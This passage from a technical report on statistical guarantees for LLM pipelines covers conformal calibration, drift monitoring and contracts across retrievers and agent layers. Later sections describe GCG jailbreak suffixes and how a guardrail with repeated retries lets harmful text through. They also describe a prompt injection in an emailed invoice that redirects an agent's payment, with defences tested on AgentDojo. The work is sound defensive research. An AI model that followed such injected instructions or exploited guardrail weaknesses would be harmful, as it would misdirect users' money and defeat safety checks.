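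The monitor also needs labels for the answers the tool withholds. Suppose the tool has become stricter and now releases only its most reliable answers. If the monitor receives feedback only on those, the tool must release some of the others, and risk errors, for the monitor to detect whether they are safe again. Labels for withheld answers make this check possible without exposing anyone to those errors.

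Kotte gives a formal version of this argument. An adversary waits for the first answer the tool releases and makes it wrong, so the observed error rate among released answers is 100% at that moment. A tool that must keep this rate below the target at all times can therefore never release anything. The tool always decides whether to release an answer before it receives that answer's label, so the same proof works even if it has the label of every earlier answer, including those it withheld. More feedback makes it easier to learn from the past, but it cannot protect against a change that begins with the next question.

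In a hospital, labels for withheld answers may take little extra work to collect. The tool already passes those questions to a pharmacist, so the firm can store the model's withheld answer and compare it with the pharmacist's. The firm also needs to check a random sample of released answers, because users would mostly report the obvious mistakes.

### When to recalibrate, restrict or withdraw

The contract should state in advance what action follows each finding, because a firm that waits for an alarm before deciding has a reason to explain the alarm away.

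| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The model, prompt or another fixed part of the tool changes | Recalibrate before using the new version |
| Questions or scores change, and there are no new labels yet | Suspend the stated probability, use a stricter threshold, and label a random sample of new questions |
| A fixed program can recognise the new kind of question, and the rest of the stream is unchanged | Restrict the guarantee to the other questions until the new kind has its own calibration set |
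| An alarm based on labelled cases goes off | Withdraw the guarantee and recalibrate on labels collected after the alarm |
| The new labels show that the target would require withholding too many answers | Keep the guarantee withdrawn until the model improves or the buyer accepts a looser target |

Saeed and colleagues switch to a stricter threshold after an alarm, but only as a temporary measure until labels from the new conditions arrive and they can certify a new threshold. They state that no guarantee is possible for a kind of change that the calibration data do not include. Even with certified thresholds and a learned risk score, three to five of 27 tests exceeded a 10% target. Choosing the threshold by how unusual an input looked made little difference.

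If the firm excludes a kind of question from the contract's guarantee, it also has to remove those questions from the calibration set and recompute the threshold.

Recalibration requires as many new labels as the first calibration did, and each attempt can fail. If a firm certifies a new threshold every month with δ = 10%, an average of up to 1.2 certificates a year would be wrong. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate in the year at 10%, the firm would need a δ of about 0.8% each month, which requires more labels or a stricter threshold.

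## Combining guarantees along a pipeline

A tool for pharmacists is often a pipeline in which a retriever searches a reference work for passages about the medicine, a language model answers from those passages, and a filter checks the answer. Each stage may have its own guarantee, but the hospital needs a guarantee for the final answer.

### Multiplying and adding levels

Delahaye and Caillaud prove a product rule for probabilistic contracts. If one component satisfies its contract at level β₁ and another at level β₂, the two together satisfy the combined contract at level β₁·β₂. For example, two components that each satisfy their contracts at 95% together satisfy the combined contract at 90.25%.

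The proof pairs a history of the first component's random inputs on which that component succeeds whatever else happens with a similar history for the second component. When both histories occur, both components succeed. If the two sets of random inputs are independent, such a pair occurs with probability at least β₁·β₂. The rule therefore requires each component to have its own random inputs, independent of the other's and outside the other's control.

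A retrieval pipeline breaks these conditions because the retriever and the model receive the same question, and the retriever controls the passages the model reads. Delahaye and Caillaud propose a wrapper for inputs that another component controls. Here, it would switch between a random passage and the one the retriever sends. The combined contract assumes nothing about the switch or the retriever's choice, so the passage becomes an open input and the model has to succeed on the worst possible one. A language model's level would probably be very low, because a misleading passage exists for almost any question.

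A weaker rule holds without independence. If both stages depend on the same history, the first succeeds on a share β₁ of histories and the second on a share β₂, so these shares must overlap by at least β₁ + β₂ − 1. For any number of stages,

P(all stages succeed) ≥ 1 − (sum of the stages' failure probabilities).

| Stages | Level of each stage | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 85.7% |
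| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | 31.6% |

With a few reliable stages, the guarantee is only slightly weaker without the assumption of independence. With many stages or weak ones, the sum rule may guarantee nothing. It is still the best possible rule if only the individual levels are known. Three stages at 95% all succeed 85% of the time if their failures never coincide, and 95% of the time if they always do.

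### Redundant filters

Coincident failures help when every stage has to succeed, because several failures then spoil only one answer. But they let more wrong answers through when one stage is meant to catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, only 0.25% of wrong answers get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 5% do. Assuming independence could make the pair look 20 times better than it is.

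Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested how realistic it is to assume that language model agents fail independently. The first paper on these contracts had multiplied the agents' reliabilities, assuming that once the first agent hands over work that complies with its contract, the second agent's success does not depend on how the first produced it. The new experiment consisted of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed over to another and a rule-based program checked whether each had kept its contract. When both agents ran the same model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. The odds of one agent failing were about 780 times higher if the other had failed.

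Two filters that each miss 5% of wrong answers and overlap this much would jointly miss 4.7%. The second filter would catch only about one in twenty of the errors that the first let through. The experiment measured broken rules rather than missed errors, so the figure may not carry over to filters. Some of the overlap could also arise because the second agent works with what the first one sends. But the association became significantly weaker when the second agent ran a different model, so sharing a model seems to matter. Whether that model came from another vendor made no significant difference. A firm that buys its second filter from another vendor should still measure how often the two fail together.

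Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose a certificate that doesn't assume independence. A run of four stages can end in 16 patterns of success and failure. The firm logs how often single stages and combinations of stages succeed or fail, and puts a confidence margin around each frequency. A linear program then computes the lowest reliability possible under any assignment of probabilities to the 16 patterns that fits these margins. In one four-stage test, raising the number of measured frequencies from ten to fourteen raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%. The method requires the firm to label every stage on the same runs, since separate tests of each stage can't show which failures coincide.

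Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence would give a higher number, but if the model has the wrong form, its estimate converges to the wrong reliability. As data accumulates, the confidence interval shrinks around that value until it no longer contains the true one. The paper includes formulas withheld from the first one, now that the patent claim has been withdrawn, and the code and contracts needed to repeat the experiment.

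### Three layers for an agent

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to agents that act in the physical world. In its example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and leave resting residents alone. A language model turns the request into a plan, which three layers check.

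- The user layer compares the plan with the instructions and the institution's policies before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer reads the sensors and decides whether the current conditions are ones in which the robot may act. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer supervises the movements themselves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

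Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The robot is safe if all three guarantees hold, and the paper gives four expressions for the probability that they do. Below, p_U, p_O and p_F are the layers' success probabilities, and p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has. The values for the robot use invented but plausible inputs of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers.

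| Name | Expression for P(safe) | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 | 77.0% |
| Pairwise rule | ≥ sum rule + the three probabilities that two given layers both fail | 83.0% |
| Inclusion–exclusion | = 1 − P(at least one layer fails) | 82.6% |
| Chain rule | = p_U · p_O\|U · p_F\|OU | 85.7% |

The pairwise rule is wrong as printed. If the three layers always fail together, 10% of the time, the true probability that no layer fails is 90%. The sum rule gives 70%, and the pairwise rule adds back 10% for each of the three pairs, which gives 100%. When all three layers fail in a run, the sum rule subtracts that run three times, once for each layer, and the pairwise rule adds it back three times, once for each pair, so the run is counted as safe. For three layers, the formula is an upper bound that exceeds the true probability by exactly the probability that all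 three fail.

The problem appears in the paper's own table, where the lower bound of 83.0% is higher than the exact value of 82.6%. The difference is the 0.4% probability that the example assigns to all three layers failing.

All three layers can't fail together more often than any two of them do, so the formula can be repaired by leaving out the smallest of the three pairwise terms:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + (the two largest probabilities that two given layers both fail).

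This gives the correct 90% when the layers always fail together. In the robot example, where each pair fails together 2% of the time, it gives 81%.

The table has another inconsistency. Inclusion–exclusion and the chain rule are both exact, so they should agree, but inclusion–exclusion gives 82.6% and the chain rule gives 85.7%. The chain-rule inputs don't match the rest of the example. If the user layer succeeds 95% of the time, the operational layer 90%, and both fail 2% of the time, then both succeed 87% of the time. So p_O|U should be 0.87/0.95, or 91.6%, but the paper uses 94%. The last factor should be 94.9% instead of 96%. With these corrections, the chain rule also gives 82.6%.

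Discussing these numbers, Bensalem and colleagues warn that as joint failures become more common, the pairwise rule gives a higher value while the true risk increases. This warning would be right for redundant filters, but the robot is safe only if every layer succeeds. If the layers' individual failure rates stay the same, more overlap between failures therefore means fewer unsafe runs.

The other three expressions are valid, but only the sum rule can be computed from separate tests of the layers. Inclusion–exclusion and the chain rule are identities, and using them requires data on how the layers behave together. To estimate p_F|OU, for example, a firm has to collect runs in which the first two layers succeeded and label the outcome of the third. If it has a random sample of fully labelled runs, it could instead count how many were safe, though the chain rule would still help it find the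 layer that causes the most failures.

### Whether an agent needs three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe deployment requires at least three separately certified layers. A plan needs approval before it starts, because physical actions often can't be undone. Nobody can check the conditions in Room 15 until the sensors have observed them, or the robot's movement until it moves. They conclude that any design with fewer than three stages either omits one of these checks or contains all three stages implicitly.

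This is a good argument for checking at three different times, but a weaker one for three separate components, because a single program that makes all three checks would count as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. The stated reason for making the boundaries visible is that outsiders can then audit each layer and estimate its factor in the chain rule. That is useful, but a hospital could also certify the robot from a random sample of complete runs, without knowing its layers.

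The number of layers needed also depends on the application. The pharmacists' tool moves nothing, so it doesn't need a functional layer. For multi-agent systems, Bensalem and colleagues expect to need a further layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person.

The paper reports no experiments and describes several limitations. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so standard methods for independent data don't give valid estimates of the layers' probabilities. The uncertainty in these estimates grows with every added layer. If several layers use the same model, they may fail together, and using different models only partly solves this because their training data overlap. Replacing the model means estimating every probability again.

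They would also like contracts whose guarantees weaken only in proportion to how badly an assumption is violated. This requires a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning, and none exists yet. Until these problems are solved, they describe their bounds as "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

### Why conformal guarantees do not chain

In contracts without probabilities, one stage's guarantee can imply the next stage's assumption, in which case the next stage's guarantee holds in every run. Conformal guarantees don't combine this way, because the model's guarantee assumes that its inputs, including whatever the retriever sends, are exchangeable with its calibration examples. The retriever's success rate determines very little about the distribution of those inputs.

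Suppose the retriever's contract counts a search as a success if the right passage is among the results. After a successful search, the model's task is easy if the other results are clearly irrelevant, and hard if they concern similar medicines. The model answers incorrectly in 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. An update then causes the retriever to return more passages about similar medicines.

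| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's success rate | 95% | 95% |
| Hard cases among its successes | 10% | 40% |
| Model's error rate when the retriever succeeds | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| Both stages succeed | 90.4% | 82.5% |

The model's error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% before the update and 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2% after it. A hospital that had combined a 95% guarantee for each stage would expect at least 90% overall but get 82.5%. The retriever still meets its contract, and the model's supplier hasn't breached its guarantee, because the assumption behind that guarantee no longer holds. A hospital that monitored only the retriever's success rate would not detect the drop in overall reliability.

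The retriever's contract could also limit hard cases to 10% of successes. This would keep the model's error rate at or below 4.8%, as long as a program can recognise hard cases and the error rates on hard cases and on the rest stay the same. But the next update might make cases hard in a way that nobody listed.

A contract can also put the probability inside the assumption, as in the stochastic contracts that Li and colleagues developed for physical systems. The model's contract might then assume only that the right passage is present with a probability of at least 95%. The retriever's guarantee satisfies this assumption, so the contracts do chain. But the model's guarantee must hold for every retriever that meets the 95% threshold, including one that finds the right passage only in hard cases. In the example, this lowers the guarantee for the whole pipeline to 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%.

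### Splitting an error budget

Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, give a guarantee for retrieval and answering together by dividing the allowed error α into a part for each stage, α_Ret and α_LLM. Each calibration question comes with a correct answer and the passage that annotators marked as most relevant. The method has three steps:

1. Keep every passage that matches the question well enough. Calibration sets this threshold so that the marked passage is among those kept with probability at least 1 − α_Ret.
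2. For each kept passage separately, sample 30 answers from the model, group the ones that mean the same, and keep the groups that occur often enough. Calibration sets this threshold on the marked passages, so that the answers kept for a marked passage include a correct one with probability at least 1 − α_LLM.
3. Return all the answers kept for any passage.

The final list lacks a correct answer only if the marked passage is missing or the answers kept for that passage are all wrong. By the sum rule, this happens with probability at most α_Ret + α_LLM, whether or not the two failures are independent.

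TRAQ avoids the problem with the updated retriever because it calibrates the model on marked passages instead of the retriever's results. The model also reads each passage separately, so passages about similar medicines can add wrong answers to the list but can't change the answers from the right passage. After an update to the retriever's ranking, the firm has to recalibrate only the first threshold. If the update also divides the reference work into passages differently, the marked passages change and the firm has to recalibrate both thresholds.

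This protection requires many sampled answers and produces long lists. The tool typically keeps around 15 passages, so it samples about 450 answers to each question. At a 90% target, GPT-3.5 returned between 6 and 13 different answers on average, depending on the dataset. Llama 2 7B returned about 15 on two datasets and 118 on TriviaQA. These lengths already reflect a search on separate data for the best division of α. The search shortened the lists by an average of 16% at the 80% and 90% targets.

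Coverage was usually above the target, partly because the model sometimes gave a correct answer from an irrelevant passage. The proof counts every such case as a failure. Li and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only answers from the marked passage, and this was close to the target. However, they calculated it by multiplying the two stages' success rates, which assumes independence between the stages. Their theorem does not require this assumption.

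The "end-to-end" guarantee covers only questions for which the marked passage is among the retriever's top 20 and a correct answer is among the model's 30 samples. The experiments used only such questions, 1,000 from each dataset. On the biomedical dataset, the retriever found a relevant passage in its top 20 for only 76% of test questions. A 90% guarantee for the covered questions would therefore be a guarantee of at most 68% for all questions. Li and colleagues suggest adding "I do not know" to the list when a classifier predicts that the model can't answer, but this reply then counts as a success.

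Error budgets fit more naturally when only one stage answers each question. In a cascade, a cheap model answers the questions on which it scores well and passes the rest to a stronger model, which may in turn pass some to a person. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the cheap model answers 600, 18 of them wrongly, and the stronger model answers 300, 22 of them wrongly. Their errors make up 1.8% and 2.2% of the 1,000 questions, and the total is exactly 4% because no question can receive a wrong answer from both models.

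*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) certifies each stage's contribution against its own budget and adds the budgets to bound the error of the whole cascade. The firm has to fix all thresholds and budgets before it looks at the certification data, because the cheap model's threshold determines which questions reach the stronger one. If the firm later makes that threshold stricter, the stronger model receives more questions and its contribution changes, so its old certificate no longer applies.

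### Calibrating the whole pipeline

The firm can also treat the pipeline as a single component. It runs the calibration questions through every stage, has a judge label the final outputs, and sets one threshold on a score for those outputs. One possible score is the share of repeated runs, including retrieval, that give a different answer. The ordinary conformal guarantee then applies to the whole pipeline, because the calibration data already reflects any dependence between stages.

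| | Error budget for each stage | End-to-end calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness | Often stricter than necessary, because the sum rule allows for the worst case | Average coverage very close to the target, if scores don't tie |
| Labels | One for each stage, such as the right passage and the right answer | One for each final output |
| When one stage changes | Recalibrate that stage, and any stage whose calibration inputs depend on it | Recalibrate the whole pipeline |
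| When the guarantee fails | Stage labels show where | Final labels show only that it has failed |

Suppose each of two stages is allowed a 5% error rate, and the model answers correctly from memory in half of the cases where retrieval fails. The pipeline's error rate is then at most 7.5%, although the hospital accepted 10%. End-to-end calibration would allow shorter lists by using the remaining 2.5 percentage points.

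Splitting the budget also requires more data. End-to-end calibration needs at least 99 examples for a 1% target. If five stages share the 1% equally, each has a target of 0.2% and needs at least 499 examples. The same questions can serve all five stages, but the stages still need 2,495 labels in total instead of 99. For a guarantee about one particular calibration set, the stages also have to share the failure probability δ, which makes every threshold stricter.

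Error budgets are most useful when one stage changes often and the other stages' calibration doesn't depend on it, as with TRAQ's retriever. In most other cases, end-to-end calibration seems better, and repeating it can take less work than the table indicates. If the firm has kept its calibration questions and their correct answers, it can run the questions through the updated pipeline and have a judge compare the outputs with those answers. This is valid only if nobody used the questions to design the update and they still represent what pharmacists ask.

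## Bounding harmful outputs and unsafe tool calls

A guarantee about harm has to depend on the worst answer in a list, whereas coverage depends only on the best. If the loss of a list is the harm that its most harmful answer could do, a bound on that loss also applies to any single answer that the tool or the pharmacist picks from the list.

When the loss measures harm, a longer list can now raise the loss but never lower it, so a stricter threshold returns fewer answers, and an empty list has a loss of zero. Conformal risk control still works because the loss still moves in only one direction with the threshold. Measuring the harm is harder, because someone has to decide which outputs are harmful and how harmful they are. The calibration cases also have to include attacks like those the tool will face, because some people try to cause harm on purpose, either as users or through web pages.

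### Passing cases to a more cautious model

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) combines a helpful model, the Primary, with a more cautious model or person, the Guardian. The Primary scores each candidate reply, and the method keeps every reply within λ of the top score. If only one remains, the method returns it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the remaining replies. For example, if the Primary scores two replies at 0.80 and 0.60, the method returns the first when λ is 0.1 but passes both to the Guardian when λ is 0.3.

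The loss is the gap, on the Guardian's scale, between the best of all the candidates and the best of those kept. Raising λ keeps more candidates and never widens this gap, so conformal risk control selects the smallest λ that meets the limit. The cases must be exchangeable, and each must have a fixed list of candidates, so free text would need a different loss.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with two replies each. Human annotators marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and rated the severity of any safety violation from 0 to 3. The test used the 3,552 prompts whose replies differed in severity and whose more helpful reply was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 served as the Primary and was told to ignore safety. The loss was the severity of the chosen reply minus that of the safer one. Each of 30 trials used 500 prompts for calibration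 and 500 for testing.

| Policy | Average excess severity | More helpful reply chosen | Cases passed to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.68 | 52% | 0% |
| Limit of 0.30 | 0.25 | 33% | 72% |
| Limit of 0.10 | 0.08 | 21% | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 16% | 100% |

The method stayed within its limits, but at the 0.30 limit it chose the more helpful reply only 3.7 percentage points more often than random routing with the same average severity. The Primary's judgments of helpfulness also matched the annotators' on only 52% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

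The Guardian in this test was a rule that picked the reply with the lower human severity label. No such labels exist for a new prompt, so a real Guardian would make mistakes that the test leaves out. The labels also seem inconsistent. The test included only pairs in which the more helpful reply was not the safer one, so the Guardian should never have picked the more helpful reply, but it did in 16% of cases. The annotators' choice of the safer reply may sometimes have conflicted with their severity ratings.

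The loss is also relative, so choosing a reply of severity 2 over one of severity 3 has a loss of zero, even though both are dangerous. A limit on this loss therefore guarantees only that the tool does not do much worse than its Guardian.

### Bounding the worst part of the distribution

An average excess severity of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of replies are one level worse than necessary, or that a twelfth are three levels worse. A buyer may care much more about the second case. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore bound the average over the worst part of the distribution, known in finance as the conditional value at risk:

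CVaR_β = average loss over the worst 1 − β of cases.

Suppose 970 of 1,000 replies have a toxicity of 0 and 30 have a toxicity of 1. The mean is 0.03, and the 90th percentile is 0, so the percentile does not reflect the toxic replies. With β = 0.9, the CVaR is the average toxicity of the worst 100 replies, which is 0.3.

The method draws many replies to each calibration prompt and keeps those that a program scores as less toxic than a threshold. The loss for the prompt is the highest human toxicity rating among the kept replies, or zero if none are kept. The method then chooses the threshold as Bates and colleagues do, but uses an upper confidence bound on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the loss instead of one on its average. The calibration prompts must be independent draws from the distribution of prompts that the tool will receive.

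Chen and colleagues suggest that a deployed tool draw replies until one scores below the threshold, which differs slightly from the procedure they calibrate. In calibration, if every reply to a prompt scored too high, the loss was zero because the tool would decline to answer. A tool that keeps drawing will eventually find a reply that passes, perhaps because the program has misjudged it. To keep the guarantee, the tool should apply the same filters as in calibration and stop after the same number of draws.

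The experiment used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that can lead models to write toxic text, and 40 replies to each from LLaMA 2 7B. Chen and colleagues calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. They set β to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, used limits from 0.15 to 0.35, and required 95% confidence. The measured CVaR stayed within the limit for all three bounds they compared. The bound that came closest to the limit, and so needed the fewest draws, relies on a normal approximation that is exact only for very large calibration sets.

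The other two bounds are valid at any sample size but are looser. With 6,000 calibration prompts, the simpler one allows for the worst 1.75% of prompts having the highest possible toxicity, even if no calibration reply was toxic. At β = 0.9, those prompts make up 17.5% of the tail. If the maximum toxicity is 1, the bound can't fall below 0.175, so it can't guarantee a limit of 0.15.

Detoxify, a program that detects toxic language, supplied the "human" ratings of these replies in place of people, and three copies of Detoxify retrained on biased data served as the machine scorers. Their rank correlations with the original ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, and the weaker scorers needed more draws. The experiment therefore shows that the method can correct one program's scores to match another's, but not how well either matches human judgement. Detoxify also rated each reply without its prompt, so "yes,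 they deserve it" could pass as harmless whatever the question was. Toxicity would be the wrong measure for the pharmacists' tool, because a reply that gives a fatal dose may contain no toxic language.

### Checking claims during generation

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks text while the language model is writing it. The method treats a likely full stop or line break as the end of a claim, and a guardrail model then estimates how safe the text is so far. If the estimate is too low, the method deletes the claim and has the language model write another. If the method gets stuck, it adds random changes to the language model's stored internal state to get more varied text.

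A second step runs this process on calibration prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the remaining risk. The method can also test many settings and certify those whose risk is below a chosen limit. Both uses assume that later prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

Kang and colleagues took test prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests, and added suffixes that the GCG algorithm had optimised to make each of two Llama 3.1 models comply. All the certified settings stayed below the risk limit of 0.10 on the test data. A reply took about 7 seconds, or under 5 with caching. Drawing ten replies and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds and had a higher measured risk.

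The theorem's proof bounds the average risk across outputs, although its wording suggests a bound on each output. For example, if 8% of outputs are certain to be harmful and the rest are harmless, the average risk is 0.08, which is within a limit of 0.10, but only 92% of outputs, not 95%, have a risk below 0.10.

A more serious problem is that the same model filters the text and grades the result, because the paper defines risk as the probability the guardrail assigns to "unsafe". Rewriting makes this worse because the program keeps trying until the guardrail accepts a text. Suppose an attack makes the language model write harmful text nine times in ten, and the guardrail misses 5% of harmful texts and accepts every harmless one. On each attempt, there is a 4.5% chance that a harmful text passes and a 10% chance that a harmless one does. If the program retries until a text passes, 4.5/14.5,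 or 31%, of attacks end with harmful text being released. If it refused after the first rejection, only 4.5% would. The certified risk could still be close to zero, because the guardrail rates the harmful texts it misses as safe.

A firm could fix the grading by having people, or at least a different model, label the released calibration outputs. The problem with the attacks is harder to fix. GCG optimised the suffixes against the language models, whereas a real attacker could also try to fool the guardrail. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the classifier and may fail against new attack strategies.

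### How an average hides a dangerous field

An agent's tool calls can do harm without containing any harmful text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that came by email, and the email contains hidden instructions to send the money to a different account. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads. If the agent follows the instructions, the payment order differs from the correct one only in the destination account.

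One approach is to judge each action as a whole, as *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does for agents that operate a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, and the loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the agent carries it out. Conformal risk control then sets one threshold for all actions, assuming that they are exchangeable. Feng and colleagues write that with a limit of 1%, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful" on average. But the limit applies to all proposed actions, including blocked ones, so the share of harmful actions among those carried out can exceed 1%, as with abstention.

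A single limit also treats all actions alike. If one action in 200 confirms a payment, a 1% limit would allow every payment to be fraudulent.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, work out this dilution for the fields of a tool call. They give each field a role. Destination fields, which the paper calls "target" fields, hold recipients and account numbers. Credential fields hold passwords and keys, command fields hold instructions to be executed, and content fields hold material such as the body of an email. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the tool lets the new value through. If role r makes up a share p_r of all fields and has a violation rate V(r), the overall rate is the sum of p_r · V(r) over all roles. No term can be negative, so an overall limit α guarantees only that

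V(r) ≤ α/p_r.

Destination fields made up about 12% of the fields in the data. A 1% limit allows 100 violations in 10,000 fields. If all 100 fall on the 1,200 destination fields, the violation rate for those fields is 8.3%.

A controller that receives only overall losses can't detect which type of field contains the violations. Rahman and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations with the same scores and overall losses. All the violations are in content fields in the first situation and in destination fields in the second. The controller must behave identically in both, so to guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% for destination fields, it would have to keep the overall rate at 0.12%. It would then block many harmless calls even in the first situation, where destination fields have no violations.

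### One threshold per role

Rahman and colleagues calibrate each role separately, applying conformal risk control to its fields with a limit specific to that role. If a field's score exceeds its role's threshold, the tool restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise withholds the field or asks a person. The guarantee assumes that calibration fields and later fields of the same role are exchangeable. A version with confidence 1 − δ uses exact binomial bounds and divides δ among the roles so that all the limits hold simultaneously.

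The score compares a field's similarity to the untrusted text with its similarity to the user's own request. It ranked a violated destination field above one that was not violated 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rahman and colleagues also used a diagnostic score that reached 93%, but it requires the attacker's goal, which is taken from the benchmark, so no deployed tool could use it.

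The tests used recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain injected instructions. With GPT-4o and an overall limit of 10%, a single threshold let through violations in 10.5% of destination fields, whereas a separate threshold for each role let none through. The 10.5% comes from one split of the data with the diagnostic score. Another table, averaged over 20 splits, gives 5.0% for the same model and limit.

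On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini and an overall limit of 10%, the tool let through every attacked destination field, even though only 2.9% of all fields had violations. Presumably the attacks affected so few fields that a tool could meet the 10% limit without blocking anything. With a separate threshold for each role, the tool again let through none of the attacked destination fields.

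These comparisons favour the new method, because its limit for destination fields was 1% while the single threshold had an overall limit of 10%. A fairer test, which used the diagnostic score, calibrated every method to 1% for destination fields. Rahman and colleagues tried four losses with a single threshold, including some that gave extra weight to dangerous or rare fields. With each loss, the rate exceeded 1% on at least one model, and the highest rate was 21.2%. Separate thresholds for each role kept the rate between 0.0% and 0.3%.

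### The cost of a strict limit

At the 1% limit, agents with a separate threshold for each role completed only 9.4% to 14.9% of their tasks, depending on the model. Comparing these rates with the deployable score shows how much of the loss the defence causes.

| Defence | Attacked runs in which a dangerous field got through | Tasks completed if the tool rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores flagged fields | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
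|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold, 10% limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One fixed threshold, modelled on an earlier defence called PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| One conformal threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Replacing the fixed threshold with a per-role threshold lowered the share of attacked runs in which a dangerous field got through from 2.1% to zero. But when the tool rejected flagged calls, it reduced completed tasks from 27.2% to 9.9%. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for bank transfers but probably not for calendar invitations.

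Small calibration sets partly explain this drawback. Each model had 145 to 531 destination fields for calibration. At a 1% limit, the rule lets through at most four violated calibration fields, and none for the smallest sets, so a single violation that scores as harmless can force a very strict threshold. The score is probably another reason. If the user writes "pay the invoice in my inbox", the correct account number appears only in the email, so it looks just as suspicious as the attacker's. The user's request also contains no trusted account number to restore.

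The task figures are estimates from recorded runs. The agents could not react to blocked calls in those runs, so live performance could be better or worse.

No violations occurred in the test data. But the paper's confidence bounds allow a true rate as high as 2.1%, so these tests alone can't confirm a 1% limit.

### Dilution by fields that nobody attacked

Calibrating by role does not remove every kind of dilution. V(r) is an average over all fields of the role, most of which may never come under attack. If π is the share under attack and V_att the share of attacked fields that the tool lets through in violation, then

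V(r) = π · V_att.

In AgentDojo, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of destination fields, so V(r) and V_att are nearly equal. A hospital's ordinary log, by contrast, might contain one attack per 1,000 payments, so a firm that calibrated on it with a 1% limit could let every attack through and still meet the limit.

Rahman and colleagues describe a version that calibrates only on attacked fields and so bounds V_att. This bound does not depend on how often attacks occur, but it assumes that later attacks resemble those in the calibration set. It seems to be the better guarantee for most buyers, because V(r) may be low only because attacks were rare.

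### Credential fields

Some roles have too few examples for any useful guarantee. For example, the calibration sets contained between 0 and 22 credential fields. The lowest limit that conformal risk control could meet for these fields averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, where some sets had no credential fields. All six models together produced about 91 credential fields. A 1% limit with 95% confidence requires about 300, even if none has a violation. Under the same conditions, 91 fields can support a limit of only about 3%.

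Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with destinations and commands. The pool is large enough for a 1% guarantee, and they observed no credential violations. But pooling brings back the dilution that the method was meant to remove. For GPT-4o, credentials were at most about 4% of the pool, so a 1% limit on the pool would permit violations in more than a fifth of credential fields. The paper describes credentials as "empirically controlled rather than individually certified". A simpler option is to send every credential field to a person, which would take little extra work because these fields are so rare.

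### Certificates and compliance

Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only where exchangeability holds or where they have recalibrated on labelled data from new conditions. If they keep the old thresholds under new conditions, they report "compliance", which means only that the measured rate stayed within the limit.

In eight cases where the model or the type of attack had changed, the old thresholds for each role met a 2% limit for destination fields every time over 20 random splits. A single conformal threshold met it 57.5% of the time. Fixed thresholds for each role, set without conformal calibration, also met the limit every time, so the improvement came from separating the roles, not from the conformal method.

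After recalibration on the new conditions, the conformal thresholds met the limit 97.5% of the time and the fixed ones 89.4%. The recalibrated conformal thresholds have a certificate, but they complied slightly less often than the thresholds from before recalibration, which have none. This is possible because the certificate limits the average rate over calibration sets, so individual sets can exceed the limit, while the old thresholds happened to be strict enough. The old thresholds have no such guarantee for a ninth case.

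Changing the form of the attack had a much larger effect. The score relies heavily on finding the attacker's text copied into a field. When Rahman and colleagues removed that text from the material the score could read, the ranking accuracy of a score based on word overlap fell from 76% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. A single threshold set before the change then let through violations in 4.8% of destination fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating a separate threshold for each role reduced this to 0.04%, but changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields. Recalibration also needs labelled examples of the new attack, which a firm will have only after someone notices the attack.

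The tests included attackers who tried several injections and used the hardest to detect, but not attackers who optimise their text with an algorithm such as GCG. The labels cover only changes to field values, so an agent can do harm without a violation in any dangerous field, for example by calling the wrong tool, paying an invoice twice or leaking private data in the body of an email.

### Harm spread over several steps

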